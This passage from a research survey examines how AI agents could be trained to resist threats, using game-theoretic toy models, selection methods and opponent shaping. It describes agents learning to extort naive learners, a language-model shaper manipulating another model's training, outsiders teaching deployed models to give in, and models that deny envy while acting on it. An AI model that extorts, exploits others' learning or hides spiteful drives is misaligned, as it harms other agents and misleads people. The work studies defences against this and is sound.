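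The essay applies the same rule to Chicken. A player that stands firm while the other yields gets 5, the one that yields loses 1, and both lose 100 if neither yields. The essay treats an average of 2 as fair. If the other player commits to standing firm, the agent should yield about 97% of the time, which keeps the other player's average just below the 2 it would have got by cooperating. Compared with the fair result, the other player gains 3 by standing firm if the agent yields and loses 102 if the agent doesn't, so it breaks even when the agent yields with probability 102/(3 + 102), or about 0.97. This is the deterrence threshold again, with a very large k.

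In that game, the rule does much better than always refusing. Against an opponent that stands firm regardless of the agent's policy, a strict refuser loses 100 every time, while an agent following the rule loses 100 only 3% of the time. In the toy threat game, where the threshold is lower and threats are rare, the rule's advantage is only 0.12 per encounter. If the agent misjudges k and threats resume, it loses an extra 23.4. Paying 30% of the time is therefore worth the risk only if the agent is about 99.5% sure that its payment probability is below the real threshold.

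The essay's advice is partly the same. It recommends that an agent refuse if it knows nothing about the other player's payoffs, and otherwise give in rarely enough to be certain that it isn't encouraging threats. Varying k in training leads to the same policy. An agent that pays 10% of the time is a profitable target for any threat-maker with k below about 1.1, which is one in nine of them. Their threats alone reduce its score by 3.1, and random threats from the rest bring it to −3.6. Never paying is therefore best for an agent that can't observe k. If the agent could observe k, it could pay each threat-maker just under the rate at which threats become profitable, and its score would improve from −0.6 to about −0.48.

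Selection favours full refusal only if the variation in threat-makers' costs includes very low ones. If k ranged only from 4 to 6, selection would favour a payment probability just under 0.29, the threshold for threats with k = 4. But low-cost threat-makers can be rare. At least when scores are exact, selection favours full refusal if 1.4% of threat-makers have costs spread between 0 and 10 and the rest have k = 5.

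Chance affects real scores, and it hides some differences between agents more than others. If every threat-maker has k = 5, it takes roughly 8,500 encounters with each agent to reliably distinguish one that never pays from one that pays 30% of the time. With varied costs, about 50 encounters are enough to distinguish an agent that never pays from one that pays 10% of the time. So without varied costs, the payment probability would mostly drift at random below the threshold. Selection would still remove an agent that drifted above it, whereas joint learning on per-encounter reward would push that agent further towards paying.

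Variation among the copies also helps keep the agent some distance below the threshold, because an agent just below it produces many copies above it, and these do very badly. For an evolution strategy with the larger random changes described above, the calculation gives a final payment probability of about 1%, even if every threat-maker has k = 5.

A comment on the essay raises an objection that varying k doesn't fully answer. A proposer could start with a 9:1 split, which the agent accepts about half the time, and offer an even split if the agent refuses. The proposer would average about 7. The rule deters unfair offers only if a refusal ends the negotiation. In the threat game, the equivalent is a threat-maker that sometimes drops its threat after a refusal. If it carries out the threat after only half of refusals, the threshold for k = 5 drops from one third to one fifth, so threatening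 an agent that pays 30% of the time becomes profitable again.

Another commenter proposed a simpler rule for the ultimatum game, which is to accept each offer with a probability equal to the share offered. An offer of $4 out of $10 would succeed 40% of the time, earning the proposer $2.40 on average. The essay's author agrees that nobody can exploit this rule but prefers the original because it accepts more offers. But the simpler rule leaves a wide margin for error about the other player's payoffs, which an agent at the edge of the threshold lacks.

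### Evidence that selection can reverse what learning teaches

No experiment has applied this procedure to threats, but two studies of other games show an outer loop favouring behaviour that ordinary learning removes. The first, *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), trained a population of 50 agents on two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns that player nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if the players pick too many. Selfish reinforcement learners neglect the river in Cleanup and overpick in Harvest, so few apples grow in either game.

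Wang and her colleagues gave agents an additional internal reward, calculated by a small neural network from how much each player had recently earned. Agents learned from the sum of this reward and the apples they collected. On a slower timescale, selection changed the network that produced the internal reward. The outcome depended on who played with whom and on whose return counted:

| Internal reward | How players were grouped | Result |
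|---|---|---|
| None | At random | Nothing earned in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| Separate for each agent, selected on its own return | At random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| None | Cooperative agents together | No better than with random grouping |
| Separate for each agent, selected on its own return | Cooperative agents together | High in both |
| Shared by all five players, selected on their total return | At random | High in both |

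An outer loop alone was therefore not enough to produce restraint. Selection produced it only when the benefits went to agents with the same motivation, either because cooperative agents played together or because the group shared one internal reward and one score. Giving each agent its own threat-makers should have the same effect, because an agent that refuses to give in then prevents threats against itself.

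Threat-makers may be unable to tell copies of one commercial model apart, so each copy's payments encourage threats against all of them. As the last row suggests, the developer could then give a group of copies the same policy and select on the group's total return, which includes the benefit of deterrence.

Selecting an internal reward instead of a fixed policy would also let candidates keep learning between rounds. If selection found a reward that penalized paying heavily enough, ordinary learning would strengthen refusal instead of eroding it. A developer would have to time selection as carefully as Wang and colleagues, who waited four million steps before starting it and judged agents by a slowly updated moving average of their returns.

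The other study, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021), shows how much the timing matters. It compares two ways of learning in repeated two-player games where players use simple strategies. A selfish learner tries small random changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own payoff. A learner following the other rule tries to raise the two players' combined payoff when they earn similar amounts, and to narrow the gap when they don't.

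In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Two selfish learners ended up cooperating in only about 6% of runs, but the pair nearly always cooperated if one of them used the alternative rule. From mutual defection, the player using this rule starts to cooperate occasionally, which lowers its own payoff. Because it cooperates conditionally, its selfish partner eventually gains by cooperating too. The player accepts a loss to change what its partner learns, as an agent does when it refuses a threat.

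McAvoy and his colleagues then let the two learning rules compete, scoring them after different numbers of learning steps. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning won. After about 60, the alternative rule took over even if it started out rare. In between, the result depended on which rule was more common at first.

Selfish learning survived in games where two selfish learners already reach a high combined payoff, even if they divide it unequally. Paying a threat-maker transfers 10 from one player to the other and leaves their total unchanged, so the weight the alternative rule gives to the total wouldn't by itself discourage paying. The effect of timing does carry over to the threat game.

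### Language models and the cost of selection

Recent work shows that selection among language models is practical, at least for small ones and without threats. Xu and colleagues trained groups of eight models on puzzles and software-use tasks. With deliberately poor hyperparameters, eight separate learners averaged 40.9% on unseen puzzles towards the end of training, while a population that could copy models and change their hyperparameters averaged 76.4%. Copying alone achieved 70.1%. With well-chosen hyperparameters, the gain from selection was only about two points. Selection helped most where ordinary learning was undoing its own progress, and rewarding agents for each encounter separately undoes their progress in learning to refuse threats in the same way.

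Their scores were noisy, so a weak model copied a stronger one only if the gap between their scores was large enough. This suits the threat game, where the gap of 9.4 between always paying and never paying would lead to copying, but the gap of 0.12 that draws refusers towards the threshold wouldn't. They also suggest letting the algorithm change an agent's written instructions, although their early attempts were fragile. A changed instruction could turn a paying agent into a refusing one in a single step, which small changes to the weights can't do.

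These runs took 2,112 GPU-hours on three of the four benchmarks and 2,880 on the fourth, for models with 4 or 9 billion parameters. Adding just one threat-maker per candidate would double those figures if each threat-maker took as many GPU-hours to train as its candidate.

Sharing most of each model's weights reduces the training time and memory needed. *PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) trained four models that set programming problems together with four that solved them. All eight used the same frozen 7-billion-parameter model and differed only in small sets of added weights called adapters. Training eight adapters took 1.31 times as long as training one on the same eight processors, although total computation still grew with the number of adapters. Each adapter takes tens of megabytes, so eight candidates with ten threat-makers each would need a few gigabytes of memory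 beyond the shared model. However, *PopuLoRA* paired models across the whole population, while the threat game would require each candidate to keep its own opponents.

The number of encounters may matter more than memory. Suppose each candidate has to refuse each of ten threat-makers 22 times before they give up, and is then scored over 50 more encounters. With eight candidates, one round takes 2,160 encounters, and a hundred rounds take 216,000. A developer could save much of this by using a language model to word the threats and a simple running estimate to decide when to make them. These threat-makers would adapt with little computation, but they couldn't invent new kinds of threat.

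Evolution strategies are another possibility. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to use them successfully to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. An evolution strategy needs only one score for each altered model, so a score that arrives after hundreds of encounters works as well as an immediate one. But it needs many scores. With Balaguer and colleagues' settings of 256 copies and 10,000 updates, learning a strategy of five numbers required 2.56 million inner loops.

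*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduces EGGROLL, a method that runs altered copies with much less computation and performs as well as an ordinary evolution strategy in multi-agent tests. The copies share the original weights, and each applies a small correction that adds little computation. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) describes the resulting speed as close to that of simply using the model, and proposes a version that needs only one evaluation for each random change. Neither version reduces the number of encounters that threat-makers need to adapt to each copy.

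Using the procedure only to choose among finished agents takes far fewer encounters. A developer that has already trained eight versions of an agent could give each its own threat-makers, let the threat-makers adapt, and deploy the version with the best score. By the same count, this takes 2,160 encounters. It can't produce an agent that refuses threats if none of the eight does, but it avoids choosing an agent whose good score depends on threat-makers that haven't yet learned that it gives in.

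## Training an agent to anticipate how threat-makers learn

Selection can find an agent that refuses threats, but only by trying many agents and waiting for threat-makers to adapt to each. Opponent shaping aims for the same result with a single agent, by choosing actions for their effect on how another agent learns. Updates to the trained agent that include a forecast of how the threat-makers will change can favor refusing, even though refusing loses more in the current encounter. One variant of Balaguer and colleagues' outer loop did this by differentiating through the other player's learning.

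### Looking one learning step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the first method in multi-agent reinforcement learning for training an agent to anticipate how another agent learns. A standard, or "naive", learner treats the other agent as a fixed part of its environment. A LOLA agent instead learns to increase the reward it would get after the other agent takes one naive learning step.

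Let a be the parameter that sets the trained agent's policy and b the one that sets the threat-maker's. V_A and V_T are their average rewards, and η is the size of the threat-maker's learning step. LOLA changes a in proportion to

∂V_A/∂a + η × ∂V_A/∂b × ∂²V_T/∂a∂b.

The first term is the naive learner's whole update. In the second term, ∂²V_T/∂a∂b measures how a change in the agent's policy alters what the threat-maker learns next, and ∂V_A/∂b measures how much that learning affects the agent. In the threat game, paying more often teaches the threat-maker to threaten more, which hurts the agent, so the second term shifts the agent's policy towards refusing.

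Which term wins in the toy game is a matter of calculation. Let a and b be the log-odds of paying and of threatening, and let q again be the probability of a threat. The agent moves towards refusing only if this expression is negative:

20 − 15η q(1 − q)²(30 − 20p).

The 20 is what the agent saves by paying, the 15 is how much more a threat earns if the agent pays, and 30 − 20p is what an average threat costs the agent. If the agent pays half the time and threat-makers threaten half the time, η has to be above about 0.5 for the agent to learn to refuse. If they threaten 90% of the time, η has to be above 7, and if they threaten 99% of the time, above 670. A threat-maker that is almost certain to threaten hardly changes in one step, so looking one step ahead gives the agent almost no reason to refuse. η also has to be above about 7 when threat-makers threaten only 1% of the time, so a LOLA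 agent that has deterred most threats can drift back towards paying.

Foerster and colleagues also left part of the forecast out of LOLA. They dropped the term that captures how being willing to pay becomes more valuable when the agent expects more threats. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores it, because its method is stable only with both terms. With the term restored, an agent in the toy game that pays more than 11 times in 12 never moves towards refusing, whatever the value of η. Small changes met the same obstacle under selection.

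Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. The LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

They did this with access to each other's parameters, which no threat-maker would offer. An agent can estimate the other's parameters from its behaviour, but less reliably. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins in a grid world, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of that player's colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time with full access and about 60% with estimates.

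### Treating all of an opponent's learning as one game

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed the one-step limit with a method called M-FOS. It treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game, in which each move is a complete episode of the ordinary game. Before each episode, M-FOS chooses its agent's policy. The opponent updates after the episode, and the process repeats, 100 times in the simplest games. M-FOS then adjusts how it chooses policies to raise its total return over all the episodes. It doesn't need to differentiate through the opponent's learning, or even know the learning rule, though in the simplest games it is given the opponent's current policy.

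In the threat game, the forecast has to extend past the point where the threat-makers give up. A threat-maker with λ = 0.95 that expects payment carries out 22 threats before it stops. Nothing visibly improves during the first 21, so any shorter forecast includes only losses. Lu and colleagues' Coin Game runs covered 16 episodes, which would be too few if each episode held one encounter.

Discounting also affects whether an agent should pay. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight, and M-FOS reduced the weight by 1% with each episode. If random threats continue in 2% of encounters, the calculated loss over 100 encounters without discounting is 707 for an agent that refuses this threat-maker and 1,000 for one that pays. With a 1% discount per encounter, the losses are 621 and 634. With a discount above about 1.7%, paying is better however long the game lasts, even for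 an agent that forecasts the threat-makers' learning perfectly.

M-FOS mostly learned to exploit its opponents. In the same prisoner's dilemma, it averaged −0.51 against a naive learner. The naive learner averaged −2.14, worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS drew it into cooperating, then switched repeatedly between extorting it and defecting. This worked because the naive learner adapted in small steps and could not keep up. Against an opponent that immediately played its best reply, M-FOS settled on something close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategy. Lu and colleagues believe M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover that strategy.

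M-FOS could exploit LOLA too. Foerster and colleagues had tested whether an agent that anticipates LOLA's own updates could exploit it, and both players did slightly worse, but they warned that a broader search might succeed. Five years later, a version of M-FOS that searched with a genetic algorithm averaged −0.73, while LOLA averaged −2.09. A version that used a standard gradient method roughly tied with LOLA, scoring −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02. An agent's resistance to one kind of opponent is therefore weak evidence that it would resist a better one.

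Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken is the closest of these games to a threat. If one player goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both go straight, each loses 100. LOLA tends to go straight after its first update, which earned it 0.94 against a naive learner, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because each assumes that it can shape the other without adapting in return.

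Even M-FOS yielded to LOLA in Chicken, averaging −0.94 while LOLA averaged 0.87, because it had to start from a random policy and LOLA committed first. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its starting policy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5. A trained agent that meets a threat-maker that shapes its opponents' learning would likewise do better if it already refused threats than if it had to work out a response.

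### When extortion turns into cooperation

LOLA and M-FOS raised the still-open question of why anticipating an opponent's learning sometimes produces extortion and sometimes cooperation. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) offers an explanation, based on agents that observe an opponent over many episodes and so can see it learn. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, these learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even if they started out always defecting. When two agents that had learned extortion then trained against each other, both became cooperative, because each one's strategy made cooperation more rewarding for the other and neither could be coerced as quickly as a naive learner.

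Groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Because they all updated slowly, no agent's policy changed while the others were observing it, so they had no evidence that defecting affects how others behave later. In groups that also included naive learners, the learning-aware agents had that evidence and came to cooperate with one another. Threat-makers that visibly adapt would have a similar role in co-training.

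The same account explains how LOLA agents behave. A LOLA agent simulates its opponent taking naive learning steps from the opponent's current policy. If it simulates only a few steps, the simulated opponent stays close to the real one, which is hard to shape, and two such agents cooperate. If it simulates 20, the simulated opponent becomes a naive learner that is easy to shape. The agent then learns to extort, and two such agents do badly because each keeps trying to extort the other.

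In the threat game, the trained agent has to look far ahead for refusal to be worthwhile, but looking far ahead also turned LOLA agents into extortionists. Like an agent that learns slowly, the trained agent might use the same ability to extort others in negotiations where it can make demands.

Meulemans and colleagues also found a reason shaping can fail. Learning agents usually update on a batch of episodes played in parallel. If a threat-maker averages over 100 encounters before each update, one refusal has a hundredth of its normal effect, while the agent still suffers the full harm of 30. An agent that counts the benefit only within its own line of encounters will miss nearly all of it. Their algorithm, COALA-PG, credits each action with the later returns averaged over the whole batch, and adds up the effects of all the actions instead of averaging them. When they trained the same neural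 networks with the M-FOS update rule, which gives too much weight to the current episode, the whole group ended up defecting.

COALA-PG agents also played a two-player version of Cleanup, a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. Players could "zap" each other, which froze the target for a while. The COALA-PG agents got naive learners to zap less and do more of the cleaning. The naive learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with other methods. So shaping can reduce direct attacks in a richer environment, even while shifting more of the cleaning onto the other player. The attacks were not threats, however, since nobody demanded anything before zapping.

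### What a varied pool of opponents does

Weis and colleagues did not use explicit forecasts. In their main experiment, unlike the staged one with the frozen agent, each learning agent played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents weren't told whom they faced. The learning agents came to cooperate with one another with both of the learning algorithms they tried, over ten runs.

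The proposed explanation is the same mechanism as in the staged version. To do well against such different strategies, an agent has to work out during a game who it is playing and adapt, which makes it vulnerable to extortion. Because both learning agents are vulnerable in this way, their attempts to extort each other push both towards cooperation.

Two further experiments support this account. Without the fixed strategies, the agents ended in mutual defection. The same happened when the researchers labelled each agent's opponent, with either the fixed strategy's exact probabilities or a marker for another learner. An agent with labels doesn't need to find out whom it is playing, so it never learns to adapt quickly, which the rest of the process depends on.

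In the staged version, pairs that used a standard algorithm called A2C moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection. A2C also produced the more effective extortionist. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 a round, and the A2C extortionist averaged about 1.25 against the frozen agent, compared with about 0.9 for the one trained with Weis and colleagues' own algorithm.

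A mixed pool like this could make an agent worse at resisting threats, even though variety usually guards against narrow habits. Suppose some threat-makers never learn and threaten every time, while the rest stop once the agent has refused often enough. Refusing everyone then beats paying everyone only if fewer than about 32% of the threat-makers never learn, according to a calculation that ignores the agent's losses before the others are deterred. The agent can do better than either policy by refusing at first and then paying whoever persists.

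That policy is easy to exploit. If the agent refuses ten threats from each threat-maker and then starts paying, a threat-maker that is trained over games of 100 encounters will learn to keep making threats, because it loses 50 by carrying out the first ten and then collects 900. The agent loses 1,200, which is more than the 1,000 it would have lost by paying from the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents escape this because they can extort in return. An agent that can only refuse needs another reason to keep refusing, such as a reward that also counts how later threat-makers treat it.

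Weis and colleagues' algorithm would face a further problem because it chooses actions by simulating only the next 15 rounds. A threat-maker with λ = 0.8 gives up after five refusals. By then the agent has lost 150, the same amount it would lose by paying in all 15 rounds. Against a more patient threat-maker, the agent would always lose less in the simulation by paying.

### Shaping between language models

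Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, carried out the first study of shaping between language models. They used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. One copy, the naive learner, saw only the previous round and updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five games, so that its score included the effects of its opponent's learning. The table gives average payoffs per round after training:

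| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with extra reward to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In Stag Hunt, both players do best if they hunt a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone.

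The first row is the most worrying for anyone who wants an agent to resist extortion. The opponent could have earned at least 1 a round by always defecting, yet its own training led it to keep cooperating for almost nothing. It did no better when Garcia Segura and colleagues chose opponents that began by cooperating about a quarter, half or three quarters of the time. Cooperating was plainly bad for the opponent here, unlike giving in to Press and Dyson's extortioner.

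In Chicken, the shaper had almost stopped swerving early in training, and its opponent learned to swerve. Without a shaper, chance determined which player ended up swerving, and each came out ahead in some runs. Giving one model the extra memory but not the longer score did not produce these effects. The shaper did not need access to its opponent's weights, so an outsider could in principle use its behaviour alone to teach a deployed model to give in, if that model keeps learning from its interactions.

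The results call for caution because the study used one model with about two billion parameters, limited each move to a single token, and didn't let the models exchange messages. A model that can explain why it is refusing, or recognise a threat from its wording, might respond quite differently. The opponents also had no training meant to protect them.

The last row used the same learning method as the first, but the shaper got its highest reward from mutual cooperation, and its opponent's payoff was 2.86 rather than 0.10. So whether shaping becomes extortion depends partly on what the shaper's reward includes. A developer could exclude from an agent's reward whatever it extracts from others, while still counting the threats it receives. The agent would then gain by discouraging threats but not by making them. Nobody seems to have tested such a reward in a game with threats, and it would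 not restrain threat-makers that other people train.

### Why threats are harder than these games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two extortionists can end up cooperating because each gains from the other's cooperation, and both do better than under mutual defection. The threat game has no such compromise. The agent does best when left alone, which gives the threat-maker 0, while the threat-maker does best when paid, which gives it 10 at the agent's expense. If both can shape each other's learning, the agent tries to teach the threat-maker that threats don't work, and the threat-maker tries to teach the agent that refusing leads to harm. Each refusal that ends in harm supports both lessons, but the agent loses 30 and the threat-maker loses only 5.

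Chicken is closer, since going straight is a kind of threat and one player's success is the other's loss. But both players can make that threat, and a collision hurts them equally. None of these experiments gives one side a harmful action that the other lacks.

The games also force the players to meet in every round, so the threat-maker can't go away, which is what refusal is supposed to make it do. The games don't include stated threats either. An agent that believes a stated threat could give in without ever refusing, and the threat-maker would then never get the evidence from which it might have learned to stop.

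### Methods meant to resist shaping

Some theorists study when a strategic opponent can exploit a learner's predictability. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) describes an earlier result about a seller that repeatedly faces a buyer using a common learning rule. The seller can extract the entire value of the trade, more than it could get from a strategic buyer. The buyer's rule has no regret, meaning that over time it does about as well on average as the best single action in hindsight. A stricter standard, no swap regret, requires that the learner could not have gained noticeably by replacing every use of one action with another.

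When one learner faces one strategic opponent, the stricter standard of no swap regret is the right one. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) explains that the no-regret learners that resist manipulation in this setting are exactly those that meet it. With several independent learners, it isn't enough for each to meet the standard separately. The paper gives algorithms that protect the learners when they all use them, but shows that no efficient method can exist in general unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

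A learner can resist manipulation in this sense and still give in to threats. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), an opponent facing a no-regret learner can always get roughly what it would by committing to a strategy and letting the learner choose its best reply. Low swap regret only prevents the opponent from getting more. In the toy game, paying is the best reply to a threat-maker that commits to threatening every time, so the guarantee still allows the threat-maker to get 10 per encounter, the outcome the developer wants to avoid.

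The problem is that regret compares the agent's actions with alternatives while holding the threat-maker's behaviour fixed, so every refusal of a real threat counts as a mistake and adds 20 to the total. If the threat-maker gives up after 22 refusals, total regret stops at 440, and the average per encounter shrinks towards zero over time. If the threat-maker never gives up and the agent keeps refusing, regret grows without limit. An agent with a no-regret guarantee against every possible opponent must therefore eventually pay such a threat-maker, and a threat-maker that can learn this has a reason to hold out.

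Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, took a more practical approach. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning made several open language models greedy in three games, one of which involved negotiating in messages. The greedy agents could exploit a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. To prevent both problems, they adapted Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that avoids LOLA's expensive second derivatives. An agent's advantage is how much better an action turned out than the agent's average in that situation. Where ordinary training reinforces an action according to its advantage, Advantage Alignment uses

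own advantage + βγ × the other agent's advantage × recent sum of own past advantages.

Here β sets the strength of the effect and γ is the discount factor. If recent rounds have gone well for the agent, the method reinforces actions that also help the other player, and if they have gone badly, it discourages those actions. The result resembles tit-for-tat. Piche and colleagues then froze an agent trained this way and let a naive learner train against it. The naive learner moved towards cooperation rather than learning to exploit the agent. The method requires the other player's rewards only during training.

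It is less clear that this would work for threats. In the toy game, paying instead of refusing helps the agent by 20 and the threat-maker by 15, so the method discourages paying only if βγ times the sum of the agent's recent advantages is below −4/3. An unexpected burst of threats could push the sum that low. But an agent that receives a threat every time and always pays gets what it expects, so its advantages are about zero and it keeps paying. After a period without threats, the sum is positive, which encourages the agent to pay the next threat, so a threat-maker could learn to make its threats rare. Reciprocity of this kind may protect an agent from new extortion without ending established extortion.

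The newest method comes closest to co-training against threat-makers. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to discover a learning rule, called DUOS. After each match, the network takes in the agent's moves, rewards and observations of its opponent, then updates the agent's policy. It has no access to the opponent's parameters, rewards or learning rule. Lee and colleagues trained it to maximise the agent's return over lifetimes of 100 matches. The agent played a copy of itself in 40% of lifetimes, a naive learner in 40%, and a player that almost always made the same move in the rest. DUOS came first on average in a tournament of shaping methods, and also when agents played copies of themselves. In training, though, copies that played each other shared credit equally, so their cooperation didn't come purely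 from self-interest.

Lee and colleagues point out that maximising return doesn't by itself make the rule robust against opponents trained to exploit it. They therefore added a further stage of six rounds. In each round they froze the rule, trained an exploiter to earn as much as possible against it, added the exploiter to the pool and resumed training. This is a demanding test because the exploiter could see the agent's current policy before choosing its own.

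For threats, the rule for choosing exploiters would need to change. How often each exploiter appears in later training depends on how much it lowers the agent's score, not on how much it earns. Suppose an exploiter learned to threaten an early version of the agent, which paid, and keeps threatening after the agent has begun to refuse. The exploiter now loses 5 each time instead of gaining 10, but the agent loses 30 instead of 10, so the exploiter appears more often than before. Training would then push the agent back towards paying a threat-maker that no longer profits. Choosing exploiters by their own earnings, and letting them keep learning after they join the pool, would avoid this.

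## How threat-makers answer refusal, and the arms races that follow

Instead of giving up when an agent refuses, threat-makers can find ways to do harm that are less damaging to themselves, threaten greater harm, commit themselves to carrying out their threats, or come to like harming others. Selection will favour any of these changes that makes threats profitable again.

### Cheaper, greater and firmer threats

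The deterrence threshold p* = k/(d + k) shows what cheaper harm does. The demand d is 10 throughout this calculation:

| Cost of carrying out a threat (k) | Deterrence threshold | Threat-maker's payoff if the agent never pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | −5 |
| 1 | 9% | −1 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Below 0, because harming is rewarding | None | Above 0 |

Refusal deters a threat only if carrying it out would leave the threat-maker worse off. If harming others is rewarding in itself, the threat-maker gains even from an agent that never gives in.

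While the cost k stays above zero, the agent can make threats unprofitable by paying less often. Threatening an agent that pays 10% of the time is profitable if k is below about 1.1. If the agent pays 1% of the time, k has to be below 0.1, so threat-makers must cut k about tenfold for each tenfold cut in payments. An agent that never pays ends this contest, because every threat with a positive cost then loses money. If a simulation lets k fall to exactly zero, threats lose nothing even against that agent, so a developer should set a realistic minimum above zero.

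Threat-makers can demand more when they threaten greater harm, because an agent trained on per-encounter reward will pay anything less than the harm threatened. If the threat-maker demands almost the full 30, the threshold falls from 33% to about 14%. If it can double the harm at the same cost and demand almost 60, the threshold falls to about 8%. But if doubling the harm also doubles the cost, the threshold stays at about 14%, because it depends on the harm done per unit of cost.

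Smaller demands can work too. In the larger simulation by Abou Chakra and colleagues, most parasites came to lay a single egg per nest, since a host that tolerates several foreign eggs also tolerates one. A demand of 1 with k = 5 is profitable only if the agent pays more than 83% of the time, but an agent that resists large demands and gives in to small ones may pay that often.

A threat-maker benefits from committing to carry out its threats when it faces an agent that weighs each threat separately, because that agent would ignore a bluffer. But if the agent refuses regardless, the commitment leaves the threat-maker worse off, because it has to carry out every threat.

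A threat-maker could go further and commit to making threats no matter how often the agent refuses. Suppose the agent eventually gives in to such a threat-maker. Over 100 encounters, the threat-maker loses money by persisting only if the agent holds out for at least 67 of them, and by then the agent has lost more than twice what it would have lost by always paying.

### A taste for harming

Suppose a threat-maker values each unit of the agent's loss at s units of its own payoff. Counting that value, it loses 5 − 30s by carrying out the threat. The threshold is about 15% when s = 0.1 and zero when s = 1/6. The size of the harm does matter here, since doubling it to 60 halves the s needed for the same effect.

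If s is above one sixth, the threat-maker would gain from harming the agent even after being paid. It might hold back to protect future payments, but in a last or only encounter, paying wouldn't prevent the harm.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. This includes a general wish to harm, hostility to a particular group, and vengefulness towards those who seem to have done wrong. An agent that punishes only to deter isn't spiteful by this definition. The paper describes several ways training could select for spite.

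Spite works as a commitment device. If others believe an agent will accept large losses in a conflict, they are more likely to comply with its demands. In the threat game, a threat-maker without spite that can choose what to do after each refusal learns to bluff, and the agent learns to ignore it. A threat-maker with spite s above one sixth carries out its threats willingly, so an agent trained on per-encounter reward learns to give in. If an outer loop selects threat-makers by what they earn, not counting the pleasure they get from harming, spite spreads.

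Wang and colleagues used such an outer loop to select internal rewards that produced restraint, but the same method could select internal rewards for harming others if harming earned more.

Refusal can reverse this selection even though it can't deter an individual spiteful threat-maker. Against an agent that never pays, selfish threat-makers learn to stop, while spiteful ones keep threatening and lose 5 each time. Selection by earnings then removes the spiteful ones. This takes generations of threat-makers, and the agent suffers the full harm in the meantime.

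### Ranking agents against their opponents

Training can also reward spite directly. If it keeps whichever agent scores highest in a shared environment, an agent improves its chances of being kept by lowering the others' scores. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld imagines a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which players occasionally get a free and undetectable chance to deduct 100 points from an opponent's score. A player that cares only about its own points has no reason to do this, but one that cares about its rank always does, and would even give up a few of its own points for the chance.

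In the toy game, a threat-maker scored by its own payoff minus the agent's comes out 20 ahead if the agent pays and 25 ahead if the agent refuses, so it will threaten every time and prefer refusal. Scoring the agent the same way doesn't encourage it to refuse, because it ends up 20 behind if it pays and 25 behind if it refuses. Choosing exploiters by how much they lower the agent's score, as Lee and colleagues did, similarly favours threat-makers that do harm for no profit.

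Oesterheld proposes splitting the participants into two groups. Each strategy plays only against the other group and competes for rank only within its own, so it gains nothing by hurting an opponent. But each strategy then meets about half as many opponents, which makes its score less reliable. Co-training already has two groups, agents and threat-makers, so a developer only needs to rank them separately.

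Language models may already be disposed to compete for rank before co-training begins. *neuralFOMO* (2025) tested eight models for envy-like behaviour. They mostly denied it when asked directly, but under quiet competition or uneven credit, several changed their choices in ways that suggested a drive to stay ahead. A developer who builds threat-makers from such models should therefore test whether they give up profit to make the agent worse off, rather than rely on asking them.

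### Retaliation by the trained agent

The trained agent can learn spite as well. Suppose it can retaliate after a threat is carried out, losing 5 itself and making the threat-maker lose 15. The threat-maker then loses 20 instead of 5 from each refusal, and the deterrence threshold doubles from one third to two thirds. Retaliation therefore turns an agent that pays half the time from a profitable target into an unprofitable one, so a score that covers many encounters could reward it.

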